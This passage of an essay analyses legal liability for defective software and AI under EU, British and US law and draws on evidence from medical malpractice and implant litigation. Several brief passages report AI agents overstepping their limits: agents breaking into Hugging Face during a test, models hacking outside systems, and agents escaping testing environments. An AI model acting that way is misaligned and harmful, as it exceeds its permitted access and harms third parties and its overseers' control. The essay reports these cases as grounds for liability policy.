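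Dempsey's minimum limits the danger, because companies cannot use paperwork to excuse a listed flaw. Courts could also treat compliance as evidence of care rather than as complete protection. Companies would then still have some reason to look for unlisted flaws, but they would lose the certainty that makes a safe harbour attractive.

### What nobody could have discovered

The state-of-the-art defence, which covers defects that nobody could have discovered, is narrow in Europe. The European Court of Justice held in 1997 that the defence depends on the most advanced knowledge accessible at the time, not on normal industry practice.

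Most bugs, including the Omnipod fault, would not qualify for the defence. It is more plausible when researchers discover a new type of flaw. Lipner's examples include cross-site scripting, in which a malicious web page tricks a browser into sending commands to another site, such as an order to make a payment. Web developers routinely wrote pages that allowed this until researchers identified it in 2000. A company sued over such a page might have been able to use the defence if it wrote the page in 1998, but not if it wrote it in 2002. A chatbot developer would struggle to use the defence for false answers, because chatbots are already known to give them.

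The defence depends on a date, and so does the restatement's definition of a defect. A bottle leaves the factory once, but the Omnipod bug arrived in an update, so a patient could have started with a sound app and received a defective one later. A court could treat each update as a new product and judge it by what was discoverable on the day of its release. A company that released updates every week could then never rely on old knowledge for long. But a company might also stop updating an old product to avoid being judged by newer knowledge, which would be bad for security. The 2024 European directive reduces this problem by taking account of the period in which the manufacturer still controls the product, including through updates.

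AI systems make the date harder to establish. A developer can change a hosted model overnight, and the claimant may not know which version she used. A system that keeps learning from its users can become dangerous after the sale without anyone deciding to change it. The claimant could argue that the defect was there from the start, because the developer released a system that could learn harmful behaviour and did nothing to limit it. To defend itself, a company would have to keep old versions, record each change and repeat its safety tests after every update. The directive adds to the pressure to do so, because a court may presume a defect if the company does not disclose relevant evidence.

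### AI tools and the PHP flaws

AI models are quickly changing which flaws a reasonable maker could have discovered. On 21 October 2026, the developers of PHP, a programming language behind about 70% of websites, released emergency patches for two critical flaws that together could let a stranger take over a web server without a password. Security researchers had reported the flaws after audits with AI models, and OpenAI said AI had found them before attackers did (Constantin, 2026, *PHP2Shell*).

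Researchers at the security company Wiz said the underlying bug was a decade old, according to *PHP Patches Fix Critical PHP2Shell RCE Vulnerabilities* (Cross, 2026). The bug remained after at least one professional review, a two-month audit of PHP's core by the security firm Quarkslab in 2024. The audit identified 27 issues, 17 of them relevant to security. *PHP Core Security Audit Results* reports that the budget covered only the most critical components, so the auditors may never have examined the code containing the bug.

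Other old flaws came to light in 2026. In May, *Finding and Exploiting a 21-Year-Old Vulnerability in PHP* (Ryan A., 2026) described a flaw found by a team that pairs AI models with human experts. In July, a researcher used an OpenAI model to build an attack on the standard version of WordPress, the website software, partly by adapting a prompt that OpenAI had used before (*Researchers Build WordPress Exploit Using OpenAI's GPT*, Infosecurity Magazine).

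A company that sold a web product built on PHP in 2016 would have struggled to use the European state-of-the-art defence even then, because PHP's source code is public and an expert reading the right part might have found the bug. The company would have had a stronger defence under the risk-utility test, since few people would expect the seller of one product to audit a whole programming language. AI tools weaken that argument for products sold now, because they make the search much easier. They also increase the risk of not searching. Wiz said that AI had made it substantially easier to turn the bug into a working attack, and *PHP2Shell Patches Land as First Exploitation Attempts Hit Sensors* (Arghire, 2026) reports that several security companies saw attempts to exploit the flaws before the patches were out.

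Courts would have to avoid judging older products by the tools of 2026. A jury that hears how an AI model found a bug may assume the company could have found it just as easily years earlier.

Companies that use PHP would also waste effort if each audited the same code. A shared audit would cost each of them very little, and liability might persuade them to pay for one, although Meyers and Gibert doubt that companies would respond to liability by supporting the free software they depend on. A careful company would probably run an AI audit of its own code before each release, record the findings and how it handled each one, and install other people's patches quickly.

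More searching also produces more known flaws, and companies cannot fix them all at once. *Experts reveal another major PHP2Shell bug* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that another serious PHP flaw, disclosed within a week of the October patches, did not get an emergency patch. Waiting may be sensible, since rushed patches can break things. But a company that runs an AI audit and falls behind on the fixes will have a written list of flaws it knew about, and in court it could be worse off than a competitor that never looked. This danger is real if courts judge software by whether the company searched and responded reasonably. If they counted only the cost of the fix, both companies would be liable for the harm, and neither would gain by not looking.

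## Which laws make software and AI companies liable?

From 9 December 2026, European Union law will make companies strictly liable when defective software injures people or damages their private property. Britain is considering a similar change. The United States has no federal law of this kind, so an American claim still depends mostly on state tort law and the licence terms.

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) sets out the European rules and replaces the 1985 directive. Member states must change their own laws to match it, and generally cannot make them stricter or more lenient than the directive. It applies to products that first reach the EU market after 8 December 2026, while older products stay under the 1985 rules. The original text said after 9 December, which left products released on that day under neither directive, and the EU corrected it in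 May 2026. No court has yet decided a case under the new directive, so any account of how judges will interpret it is partly a guess.

### Software as a product

Article 4 of the EU Product Liability Directive lists software as a product alongside physical goods and electricity, and software counts however customers receive it. *EU Product Liability Directive Reform* (Pliauskaite, 2024) counts both software as a service and AI systems as products, so a hosted model has the same status as a program on a laptop. Free software is also covered if a company supplies it in the course of a commercial activity, so a free chatbot can be a defective product.

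The chatbot's answers are harder to classify. According to the directive's preamble, information is not a product, so the publisher of an e-book is not strictly liable for bad medical advice in it. If a pharmacy's chatbot recommends a dangerous dose, the developer may argue that the harm came only from information. The customer would answer that the product is the system that generated the advice. Her argument seems stronger because the developer supplies a system rather than a fixed text, but the courts will have to settle the question.

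### Which losses count

Only individuals have a right to compensation. They can claim for death, physical injury and medically recognised psychological harm. They can also claim for damage to property, unless they use it only for work, and for the destruction or corruption of data that they do not use for work. Compensation covers the financial losses that result from these harms, such as wages lost during a hospital stay.

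This list leaves out most of what goes wrong with business software. The wholesaler that lost $2 million in profit when a bug deleted its orders could claim nothing, because it is a company, its data was for professional use and nobody was hurt. Mortenson could not have claimed for its mistaken bid either. Data theft also seems to fall outside the directive, because copying a file neither destroys nor corrupts it. *Agents IA* (2026), an article in the French trade publication ActuIA, says that a firm selling an AI agent, which carries out tasks on a user's behalf, under its own brand is strictly liable if the agent injures somebody but not if it loses their money. ActuIA's example is JPMorgan, which leaves its customers to bear the losses its AI agent causes.

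The directive therefore gives the maker of an insulin app a strong reason to test, and the maker of accounting software hardly any.

### Who has to pay

The manufacturer is liable, and a company counts as the manufacturer if it develops a product or puts its own name on one. A pharmacy that offers a chatbot under its own brand could therefore be liable as the manufacturer even if it wrote none of the software. If the fault lies in the underlying model, the model's developer may also be liable as the maker of a defective component. An injured customer can collect full compensation from either company.

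When the manufacturer is outside the EU, an injured customer can also claim from the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative in Europe. If there is neither, she can claim from the business that stores and ships the product. A shop must name its supplier within a month of being asked or become liable itself, and some online marketplaces face the same rule. These rules spare her from having to pursue a company in California or Shenzhen. They help much less when people download a program directly from a foreign developer, which may have no importer, representative or warehouse in Europe.

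As under the 1985 directive, companies cannot exclude or limit this liability by contract. But the ban protects only the injured person, so companies can still agree among themselves who bears the final cost. An indemnity like OpenAI's might make the pharmacy reimburse the developer, if national contract law allowed it. The directive also lets a manufacturer agree not to recover its losses from a small firm that supplied faulty software for its product. A manufacturer that signs such an agreement has good reason to run its own tests on the software.

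If a criminal exploits a defect, the manufacturer still owes the victim full compensation, although the victim's own carelessness can reduce the award or defeat the claim. American manufacturers have sometimes escaped liability when criminals exploited defects.

### How an injured person would prove a defect

In Europe, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider all the circumstances, including foreseeable uses, the needs of the intended users, cybersecurity requirements and any recall. Claimants do not have to propose a reasonable alternative design, whereas in America they usually do. Whether to count the cost of finding a bug may therefore matter less in Europe, although companies will presumably argue that nobody is entitled to expect bug-free software.

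Suppose an American company releases an insulin app in Hungary in 2027 with the same decimal fault as the Omnipod app, and a patient takes an overdose. She must prove the defect, her injury and the link between them, but two presumptions in the directive make this easier. A court will presume a defect if an "obvious malfunction" caused the harm during reasonably foreseeable use, and turning ".2" into 2 is an obvious malfunction. It will then presume that the defect caused her injury if the injury is typical of such a defect, and dangerously low blood sugar is a typical result of too much insulin. The company can try to rebut both presumptions.

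The pharmacy's customer has a harder case because the chatbot may give a safe answer the next time anyone asks the same question, and she cannot examine the model. If she shows that her claim is plausible, a court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, such as its test results, while protecting its trade secrets. If the developer does not comply, the court will presume that the chatbot was defective.

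Even with the documents, the customer might not be able to explain why the model gave the answer. Article 10 gives a further presumption to claimants who face "excessive difficulties" because of technical or scientific complexity, but she would still have to show that a defect was likely. One dangerous answer might be enough, or a court might want evidence that the chatbot gives such answers more often than people are entitled to expect.

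These rules should change what companies record as well as what they test. A company with no test results will find it hard to rebut a presumption, but one with good records may have to hand over a list of bugs it knew about and never fixed. In *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), the law firm Reed Smith advises companies to work out now where they keep their design, testing and update records. It also warns that many member states do not protect the advice of a company's own lawyers from disclosure.

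### Updates and defences

Under the 1985 directive, a manufacturer could escape liability by showing that the defect probably did not exist when it first put the product into circulation. The maker of the insulin app might have used this defence if it had introduced the decimal fault in an update. The new directive keeps the defence, except for defects in software or updates within the manufacturer's control and defects that consist of a missing update needed for safety.

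A company still controls a product if it is able to supply updates, so most connected products probably stay under the company's control for years. The state-of-the-art defence depends on what could be known throughout that period, as well as at release. If a company learns of a dangerous flaw in a 2027 product and does nothing until somebody is hurt in 2030, it could not defend itself by showing that nobody knew of the flaw in 2027.

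Geer complained that some makers of cheap routers could no longer rebuild their own software. Under the definition of control, such a company might argue that it lost control of the product when it lost the ability to supply updates, and so should be judged only on what it should have known up to then. A court could answer that the company gave up that ability by choice, but the definition does not address whether that matters.

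Two other defences matter for software. A manufacturer is not liable if complying with a legal requirement caused the defect, and the maker of a component is not liable if the fault lay in the design of the product that contains it. A model's developer might use the second defence if the pharmacy's own instructions led the chatbot to give the dangerous answer.

The right to compensation normally ends ten years after the product reached the market, or 25 years if an injury was slow to appear. A substantial modification, roughly a change that adds to the danger and was not foreseen in the original risk assessment, starts a new ten-year period. A heavily modified product therefore seems to count as a new one, but this rule is hard to apply to a hosted model that its developer alters every few weeks. It may also be unclear whether a model first released in 2025 and greatly changed in 2027 falls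 under the old directive or the new one.

### Open-source software

The directive does not apply to free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity, so a volunteer who publishes a library is not liable under it. If a company builds that library into a product and the library fails, the company is liable for the harm. The argument from inspection and repair also supports holding the company liable rather than the volunteer.

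A company that sells Linux can be liable even if it publishes the source code, which would have protected it under Geer and Kamp's proposal. A hobbyist can avoid liability even if the code is closed, because a manufacturer is not liable if it proves that it never placed the product on the market or put it into service, and both terms require a commercial activity. Open-weight models from large companies, such as Meta's Llama, are harder to classify, but a court might well consider their release commercial.

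### What the member states have done

By late summer 2026, according to Reed Smith, only three of the 27 member states had written the directive into national law. Hungary did so in December 2025, Lithuania in June 2026 and Croatia in July. Twelve others had prepared drafts. Germany, Slovakia and the Netherlands were the furthest along of these and aimed to finish in the autumn. Seven had taken first steps, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known public progress. More countries may have passed their laws since, but it is very unlikely that all 27 will meet the 9 December deadline.

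A person generally cannot enforce a directive directly against a private company. In a country that is late to adopt the directive, such as Spain, an injured user might have to rely on the old national law, interpreted as broadly as a judge is willing to interpret it. The European Commission can take late governments to court. The Brussels Times' *EU targets majority of member states for missed deadlines on key reforms* (2026) describes the first step, a letter of formal notice that gives a government two months to reply. The Commission sent such letters over other directives in September 2026.

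National differences remain even though the directive is meant to produce uniform rules. Finland plans to continue to bar the state-of-the-art defence. Finland and Sweden have also drafted looser versions of the test for excessive difficulties, which might help people injured by AI systems, but Reed Smith doubts whether the directive permits them. According to Inside Privacy, a blog by the law firm Covington, Danish courts could order a company to compile new documents from its existing information, while the Finnish draft does not allow fines for refusing to disclose. A company that sells the same program everywhere will probably prepare for the strictest of these rules.

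### Fines under the Cyber Resilience Act

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act imposes product security duties on manufacturers, and regulators can fine those that break them. According to Martin (2026), in *UK to look at making software companies liable for cyber breaches*, the fines can reach €15 million or 2.5% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, and the main duties begin in December 2027.

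A fine does not compensate anyone, but regulators can fine the maker of insecure accounting software before an attack happens and without proof of losses. The act can therefore put pressure on companies whose customers have no claim under the liability directive. Its weakness is that a company can stop improving security once it satisfies the regulator, as with Dempsey's safe harbour.

The two laws also work together. Courts must consider cybersecurity requirements when deciding whether a product is defective. If a manufacturer broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred, the court will presume a defect. From late 2027, if a device lacks a required security feature and someone's family photographs are destroyed as a result, that person could probably prove the defect by showing that the manufacturer broke the act, without expert evidence on how the device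 should have worked.

### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

The Commission proposed a separate law for AI on 28 September 2022 and revised it in 2024 to fit the EU's AI Act (Council of the European Union, *AI Liability Directive*, 2024). The proposal set common rules on disclosure and the burden of proof for fault-based claims (Council of the European Union, 2024). It would not have introduced strict liability, because claimants would still have had to prove that somebody was at fault. The rules would have helped them get documents and link the fault to what the AI system did.

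The proposed AI Liability Directive mattered because national fault rules can cover losses that the product directive leaves out. For example, a job applicant rejected by a badly tested hiring system has suffered no physical injury and lost no property or data. She might still sue the employer for carelessness, and the proposal would have made that carelessness easier to prove.

The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025. When the European Parliament debated the decision on 22 October 2026, Commissioner Jozef Síkela blamed "a big reluctance by the Council", where the national governments sit, and said there was no prospect of early agreement. He added that the AI Act and the new product directive already covered some aspects of liability (Soares, 2026, *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad*). Brando Benifei, an Italian Socialist who helped to negotiate the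 AI Act, had argued in an earlier interview that fines under the act may punish a company without compensating its victims.

The debate split the centrist parties that support the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reports that Socialists and Greens called for a new liability law. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, argued that when a phone charger explodes, people call it "cheap, dangerous junk" and hold the manufacturer liable. The Swedish centre-right member Arba Kokalari replied that the AI Act already gave the EU a full set of rules and that the left was living on "a completely different planet". Her reply is weaker because parts of the AI Act are not yet in force, and a package she led through the Parliament had delayed a core part of it. Her party was also somewhat divided. Soares notes that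 the German conservative Axel Voss wanted an international inspection regime for AI that included liability requirements.

Van Sparrentak's comparison is a little out of date, because from 9 December a new AI product that injures somebody will fall under the same European rules as a phone charger. But those rules don't cover some other kinds of harm. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test. Hugging Face could not use the product directive, because it is a company. A developer could also argue that a model still being tested had never been placed on the market or put into service. Van Sparrentak wants the new law to cover testing and development, which would address that argument. Interviewed in Jahangir's *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (2026), Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI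 governance, similarly says that neither the public nor European businesses are fully protected when big companies run experiments that cause harm.

### British proposals

Britain's Consumer Protection Act 1987 put the first European product liability directive into British law. Parliament wrote the Act with physical goods in mind, and it is unclear whether downloaded software counts as a product. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, took up that question in its *Product Liability Terms of Reference* (2025). On 8 October 2026, it published its provisional view that the definition of a product should include software and AI systems however they reach the user.

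The proposals in the Law Commission's *Product liability* consultation otherwise largely resemble the European directive. They would let people claim for destroyed or corrupted data and make more businesses in the supply chain liable, including online marketplaces. Courts could presume a defect when a claimant had exceptional difficulty with evidence, and the company could try to rebut the presumption. The existing defences would stay, with changes for digital products. Unlike the directive, the proposals would name the design features of social media platforms as products. Platforms could then face claims over features that damage users' mental health, though claimants would still have to prove the defect and the harm.

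These are proposals for consultation, which closes on 14 January 2027. The law firm Osborne Clarke expects the final report in October 2027, and Parliament would then have to legislate. Northern Ireland will have such rules much earlier because it is due to adopt the EU directive by 9 December 2026, according to CMS's *Product liability reform*. The same faulty app could then lead to strict liability in Northern Ireland, while a court in England would still have to decide whether the app was a product.

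In its budget of 28 October 2026, the British government separately promised to consult in 2027 and "consider where liability for cyber breaches should sit". Martin reports that this was one bullet point in a 166-page document but the first formal pledge of its kind by a British government. Ministers have not decided whether to let victims sue, impose duties on vendors, or do both.

The kinds of harm a liability law covers matter because cyberattacks cause mostly financial harm. The 2025 attack on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover cost the British economy an estimated £1.9 billion. A law that covers only injuries, private property and personal data would do very little about such losses, and neither the European directive nor the Law Commission's proposals go much further.

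Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, has argued that "we know how to build secure products and services" but that companies have too little commercial reason to do it. If he is right, liability could improve security fairly quickly, because companies would only have to adopt methods that already exist. The Business Software Alliance, whose members include Microsoft, Oracle and Amazon Web Services, has lobbied against such measures, arguing that they would stifle innovation. This objection is more plausible for a rule covering every business loss than for one limited to a short list of well-known flaws.

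### The American plan of 2023

The Biden administration proposed shifting liability to software makers in its National Cybersecurity Strategy of March 2023. The administration planned to work with Congress on a law that would prevent companies with market power from "fully disclaiming liability by contract" and set higher standards of care for software in certain high-risk uses. A safe harbour would protect companies that developed and maintained their products securely.

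This plan was based on negligence, not strict liability, since a company that met the standard of care would owe nothing. It would still have changed the result in cases like Mortenson's, where the licence was decisive. But Congress has never passed such a law. Martin attributes the delay to disagreement over how to define the standard of care.

Strict liability would have spared lawmakers from deciding how much care is enough, but they would still have had to decide which flaws make a program defective, which is about as hard.

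Techdirt, a technology blog, also objected that code is a form of expression, so a law on how to write it could violate the First Amendment's protection of free speech. This seems a weak objection to making Insulet pay for an overdose, because such a rule concerns what the app did to the patient and leaves programmers free to write it as they like. The objection is stronger against a safe harbour that rewards particular ways of writing code, though a company could still choose to forgo the safe harbour.

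Techdirt also doubted that a safe harbour would save companies much money, because they might need an expensive lawsuit to prove they qualified, which large firms could afford but individual programmers could not. The strategy targeted companies with market power, but Techdirt feared that courts would read "market power" so broadly that it covered volunteers. A statute could prevent that by explicitly exempting non-commercial software, as the EU directive does.

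### Bills in Congress

More recent American proposals concern AI and not software in general. They differ mainly in what a claimant would have to prove.

The AI LEAD Act, which the Democrat Dick Durbin and the Republican Josh Hawley introduced in the Senate in September 2025, is the closest to the European directive. It would treat AI systems as products and create a federal claim against their developers. Someone suing over a bad design or a missing warning would have to prove a lack of reasonable care, but the bill also allows claims over defective and unreasonably dangerous products without such proof. Injured people, the US attorney general and the states could all sue. The bill counts financial loss, damage to reputation and mental anguish as harm, as well as physical injury, so it would cover many losses that the European directive leaves to contract. It would also restrict contract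 terms that limit developers' liability.

Hawley announced a second, narrower bill on 29 September 2026, after AI companies disclosed that their models had hacked outside systems. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reports that his plan would make developers liable for designing an agent recklessly and users liable for deploying one recklessly. The bill would also make clear that the criminal penalties for hacking apply to AI companies and to people who use agents to commit crimes. Hawley's examples of harm were an agent that crashes a hospital's emergency room and one that shuts down a bank so that people cannot get their money.

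Recklessness is harder to prove than negligence because it usually means that somebody knew of a serious risk and ignored it. A developer that ran a few standard tests and missed a danger might be careless but would hardly be reckless. Hawley's plan would therefore give companies less reason to test than ordinary negligence law does, unless its penalties were much heavier. It might even reward a developer for not looking closely, since it is harder to show that a company knew about a risk nobody investigated.

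The draft SAFE AI Act would go further in this respect. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), it would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. A model can do something unintended even when its developer has taken every reasonable precaution, so liability for all such actions would in effect be strict. The claimants would be third parties, such as Hugging Face, that never accepted the developer's terms. The draft would also place government evaluators inside AI companies. These evaluators could tell a court or regulator much more about a developer's testing than outsiders normally learn.

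None of these proposals had become law by 6 December 2026. The SAFE AI Act was still a discussion draft with a single Republican backer, and most of its measures would take 18 months to take effect. The current Congress ends in early January 2027, and any bill it has not passed by then will lapse.

Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told Hawley's hearing on 30 September that AI companies could be held to account under existing state tort law and the Federal Trade Commission's ban on unfair and deceptive practices. California has already sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face. Ohm was less hopeful about criminal law, because hacking offences often require proof of intent, a requirement lawmakers wrote for human offenders. He urged Congress to adopt strict liability for AI developers.

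### Competition with China

Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports that senators from both parties argued at the hearing that liability would give AI companies more reason to prevent attacks by their agents. Most of Hawley's fellow Republicans on the panel were more worried about China. Joni Ernst of Iowa acknowledged the fears about AI but said the country "must continue to innovate" and not fall behind. President Trump has taken a similar position. The day before the hearing, AI executives signed a commitment to certain safety values at the White House, and Trump called the commitment "morally binding". Andy Kim, the panel's senior Democrat, replied that the country could not rely on voluntary commitments from the companies.

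Kokalari argued similarly in Strasbourg that Europe must lead in developing AI if it wants to shape the world's rules. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member, responded by citing reports of agents that had escaped their testing environments. Those reports show why safeguards matter, but they do not address the cost of liability to European companies.

Liability normally depends on where a product is sold or does harm, not on where its maker is based. A Chinese company that sells an AI product in Europe will face the same directive as a French one, and an injured customer may be able to collect from the Chinese company's importer or representative. Strict liability would therefore not necessarily put American and European companies at a disadvantage in their home markets.

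The objection is stronger when a foreign developer has no assets within a court's reach. A Chinese laboratory can publish a model's weights without opening an office in Europe or America. An American developer could then pay damages for a fault that a Chinese rival would never pay for, and might release fewer models or spend less on research. Holding businesses liable for the foreign models they deploy would narrow this gap, as the European directive does by treating a company that puts its name on a product as the manufacturer. A pharmacy choosing between two models would then have to consider whether it could recover its losses from the developer if a model gave a dangerous answer.

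## What did liability change in medicine?

In the United States, a patient who sues a doctor for malpractice must prove negligence, usually with testimony from another doctor that the treatment fell below the profession's standards. Patients suing the maker of a drug or device can use product liability law. Researchers have mostly studied the effects of increasing or reducing liability under one of these rules, and have rarely been able to compare the two directly. The evidence from medicine is therefore better on whether the threat of paying damages changes behaviour than on whether strict liability changes it more than negligence does.

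Device makers must also satisfy the FDA before selling most of their products. The maker of a pacemaker must submit clinical evidence that it is safe, while the maker of an X-ray machine usually has to show only that it is equivalent to one already on sale. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that approval through the stricter process overrides most product liability claims under state law. *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2024) found that lawsuits over devices approved this way fell after the ruling. An American company may therefore face less liability for a pacemaker than for an X-ray machine.

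### Patients who cannot sue

Under a 1950 Supreme Court decision, *Feres v. United States*, members of the armed forces on active duty cannot sue the government for malpractice by military doctors, but their families and retired members can. The distinction can look arbitrary. Task & Purpose, a military news site, describes a reservist named Carter who could not move his arms or legs after an operation at a military hospital. The Supreme Court declined to hear his case, and Justice Clarence Thomas objected that a veteran could have sued over the same treatment by the same staff.

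Active-duty military patients could not sue over treatment on a base, but they could if the military sent them to a civilian hospital. Michael Frakes and Jonathan Gruber used this difference in *Defensive Medicine* (2019) to estimate what doctors do when a patient cannot sue. Defensive medicine means tests and treatments that doctors order mainly to protect themselves from lawsuits. According to the NBER's summary, *Medical Spending Is Higher When Doctors Can Be Sued* (2018), they used records from 2003 to 2013 covering nearly 12 million people and focused on hospital inpatients.

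Military and civilian hospitals differ in ways other than immunity from lawsuits, so Frakes and Gruber used families and retired members, who could sue over treatment at either, to measure those other differences. In an invented example, treatment on a base costs 12% less than treatment elsewhere for active-duty patients and 7% less for families and retired members. The 7% reflects the other differences between the hospitals, and the remaining 5 percentage points are the estimated effect of immunity. As a second test, they looked at military hospital closures, which moved many active-duty patients to places where they could sue.

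Both methods showed that patients who could not sue received less care. Spending on their care was about 5% lower, and they had 22% less diagnostic testing. Frakes and Gruber found no sign that these patients were more likely to die or to return to hospital. They called the evidence "suggestive", and there are reasons to be careful with it. Soldiers are healthier than most patients, so a small increase in deaths would be hard to detect. Private doctors might also react more strongly to the threat of a lawsuit, because military doctors are more often on a salary and families who sue over treatment on a base sue the government rather than the doctor.

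The wider research also offers little evidence that malpractice law improves care. *Malpractice Liability and Health Care Quality* (Mello, Frakes and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 37 studies. Of the 20 that examined deaths outside obstetrics, 15 found no link between deaths and the risk of being sued, and five found limited evidence of one. None of the seven studies of readmissions and avoidable admissions found a link. In obstetrics, nine studies found no link and seven found limited evidence of one.

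*Malpractice Liability and Quality of Care* (Sage and Underhill, 2020), an editorial published with the review, pointed out that 21 of the 37 studies measured liability at least partly by the number or cost of claims, or by the price of insurance. Bad care produces claims, so the doctors who seem to face the most liability may also make the most mistakes, which could hide a real benefit of liability. The military study avoids this problem because a patient's legal status does not depend on how good the hospital is. Sage and Underhill also noted that doctors often don't know their own state's law, and that many negligently injured patients never sue while others sue without good reason. A doctor who sees little connection between careful work and avoiding lawsuits has little legal reason to be more careful.

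The standard of care that the law sets for doctors may affect quality more than how much they have to pay in damages. In *Does Medical Malpractice Law Improve Health Care Quality*, Michael Frakes and Anupam Jena examined states that had changed this standard. Treatment seemed to improve where the standard rose and did not seem to get worse where it fell. In an earlier version of the study, which looked at reforms such as caps on damages, they estimated that liability played "at most a modest role" in quality.

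The 22% figure is a reason to doubt that more software testing always means more safety. A company that cannot tell what a court will consider reasonable might run tests that look good in a courtroom but find few bugs. However, a test that finds a bug protects everyone who later uses the program, while a scan helps only one patient, so a little extra testing is more likely to be worth its cost in software than in a hospital. Doctors also have insurance and are often employees, while a software company sets its own testing budget and may pay its own damages. The nearest medical equivalent would be to hold the hospital as a whole liable, which Mello and colleagues and the editorial both favour.

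### The anaesthesia claims

Anaesthesia is the usual example of liability making medicine safer. Around 1980, anaesthetists made up about 3% of insured American doctors but accounted for about 11% of the money paid to injured patients. In 1982 a television documentary warned that thousands of people a year would die or suffer brain damage from anaesthetic accidents. The insurer of Harvard's teaching hospitals was paying heavily for such accidents, and a committee of Harvard anaesthetists reviewed them. In 1985 the hospitals adopted standards that required an anaesthetist to stay in the room throughout an operation and to monitor the patient's breathing and circulation continuously. The American Society of Anesthesiologists adopted similar national standards in 1986 and later required the pulse oximeter, a finger clip that measures oxygen in the blood.

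From the mid-1980s the society also collected insurers' files on closed claims. One hospital might see such a disaster only once in several years, so its staff could easily blame bad luck. The pooled files showed the same accidents recurring, especially ones in which a patient stopped getting enough oxygen and nobody noticed. In 1989 reviewers of about 1,100 claims judged that better monitoring would have prevented nearly a third of the injuries.

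Deaths from anaesthesia fell, although nobody is sure by how much. The Institute of Medicine reported in 1999 that they had dropped from about one in 5,000 anaesthetics in the early 1980s to one in 200,000 or 300,000. The anaesthetist Robert Lagasse disputed this in 2002, after finding about one death in 13,000 at the hospitals he studied. Anaesthetists' inflation-adjusted insurance premiums also fell.

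The law professors David Hyman and Charles Silver (2005), in *The Poor State of Health Care Quality in the U.S.*, credit the threat of lawsuits with much of this improvement. Liability certainly contributed, because it made accidents expensive enough for insurers and anaesthetists to investigate and left a detailed file on each one. But the profession had other reasons to act, including the documentary and earlier research on human error in operating theatres, and the oximeter had only recently become practical.

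It is also uncertain how many lives the monitoring standards saved. John Eichhorn, who helped write the Harvard standards, counted serious accidents among relatively healthy patients at those hospitals. There were ten in 757,000 anaesthetics before the standards and one in 244,000 afterwards. At the old rate, the second group would have had about three, so the difference could be due to chance. A Danish trial with more than 20,000 patients found that oximeters helped staff notice low oxygen but did not measurably reduce deaths or complications. In 2006, the team that ran the claims project reported that the share of claims involving death or brain damage had been falling since 1975, and that the decline was apparently unrelated to the new monitors.

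Software companies could copy the pooling of claims more easily than any other part of this history. A single company may see a kind of failure once, while an insurer or trade body with files from hundreds of companies could see that it keeps happening and tell everyone to test for it. Confidential settlements would make this harder, so a liability law might need to require companies to share what they learn. Pooling would probably work best for familiar flaws such as buffer overflows. The oximeter would be harder to copy. It works in any operating theatre because anaesthetists do much the same job on every patient, whereas no single software monitor could catch both a wrong insulin dose and a deleted order. Software developers also have no professional body that could make them all adopt a safety tool.

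### When suppliers left the implant market

The strongest evidence that liability can suppress innovation comes from implants. In the 1980s Vitek was the leading American maker of artificial jaw joints. The joints began to break up inside patients, and a large number of lawsuits drove Vitek into bankruptcy in 1990. The patients then sued DuPont, which had supplied about five cents' worth of plastic for each joint and had earned a few thousand dollars in total. *When does product liability risk chill innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2019) reports that 1,605 patients and spouses joined 651 lawsuits. DuPont won every case that went to trial, but the litigation took ten years and cost it more than $40 million.

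DuPont and several other large suppliers then stopped selling materials for permanent implants. In an industry survey, about 60% of suppliers said they were unwilling to sell to implant makers, mainly because they feared lawsuits. To measure the effect on innovation, Galasso and Luo compared patents for implants with patents for other medical devices. They left out jaw and breast implants, whose own failures might have discouraged inventors. After 1990, patents for the remaining implants fell by 36% relative to other devices. American companies' implant patents also fell relative to those of foreign companies, which could more easily buy materials abroad. This makes it more likely that the loss of suppliers caused the decline.

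Galasso and Luo use a simple model to explain the suppliers' decision. Suppose the value implant makers place on a unit of plastic, after their own development costs, is spread evenly from 0 to 1, and the plastic costs nothing to make. Without liability, the supplier earns most by charging 0.5, and half of the implant makers buy. If each unit brings an expected liability cost of l, the most profitable price rises to (1 + l)/2. When l is 0.4, the price is 0.7 and only 30% buy. When l reaches 1, no implant maker would pay enough to cover the risk, so the supplier leaves the market. Leaving costs a company like DuPont very little, because it sells nearly all its plastic to other industries. This may be why Galasso and Luo found no decline in patents for the plastics themselves.

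In 1998 Congress protected suppliers from liability if they had no part in designing or making the implants. Implant patents recovered about four or five years later. Galasso and Luo put the loss from devices that were not developed at $4.1 billion a year or more. They did not calculate how many injuries those devices might have caused, so the net effect on patients is unknown.

DuPont's experience shows that winning in court is not enough to keep a supplier in a market, because the lawsuits can cost far more than the sales are worth. AI could have the same problem, since large suppliers sell general-purpose products to small companies that might go bankrupt after a serious accident. A developer that earned a few hundred dollars a year from a pharmacy's chatbot, and feared a claim for millions, might forbid medical uses. It would then have no reason to test its model's answers about doses.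 However, DuPont sold an ordinary plastic and had no part in designing the artificial joint, whereas an AI developer shapes the answers that may hurt somebody. The developer of a hosted model can also test those answers and correct them for every customer. A protection like the 1998 law for suppliers of implant materials would make more sense for a volunteer whose software library ends up in a medical device.

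### Lawsuits and safer devices

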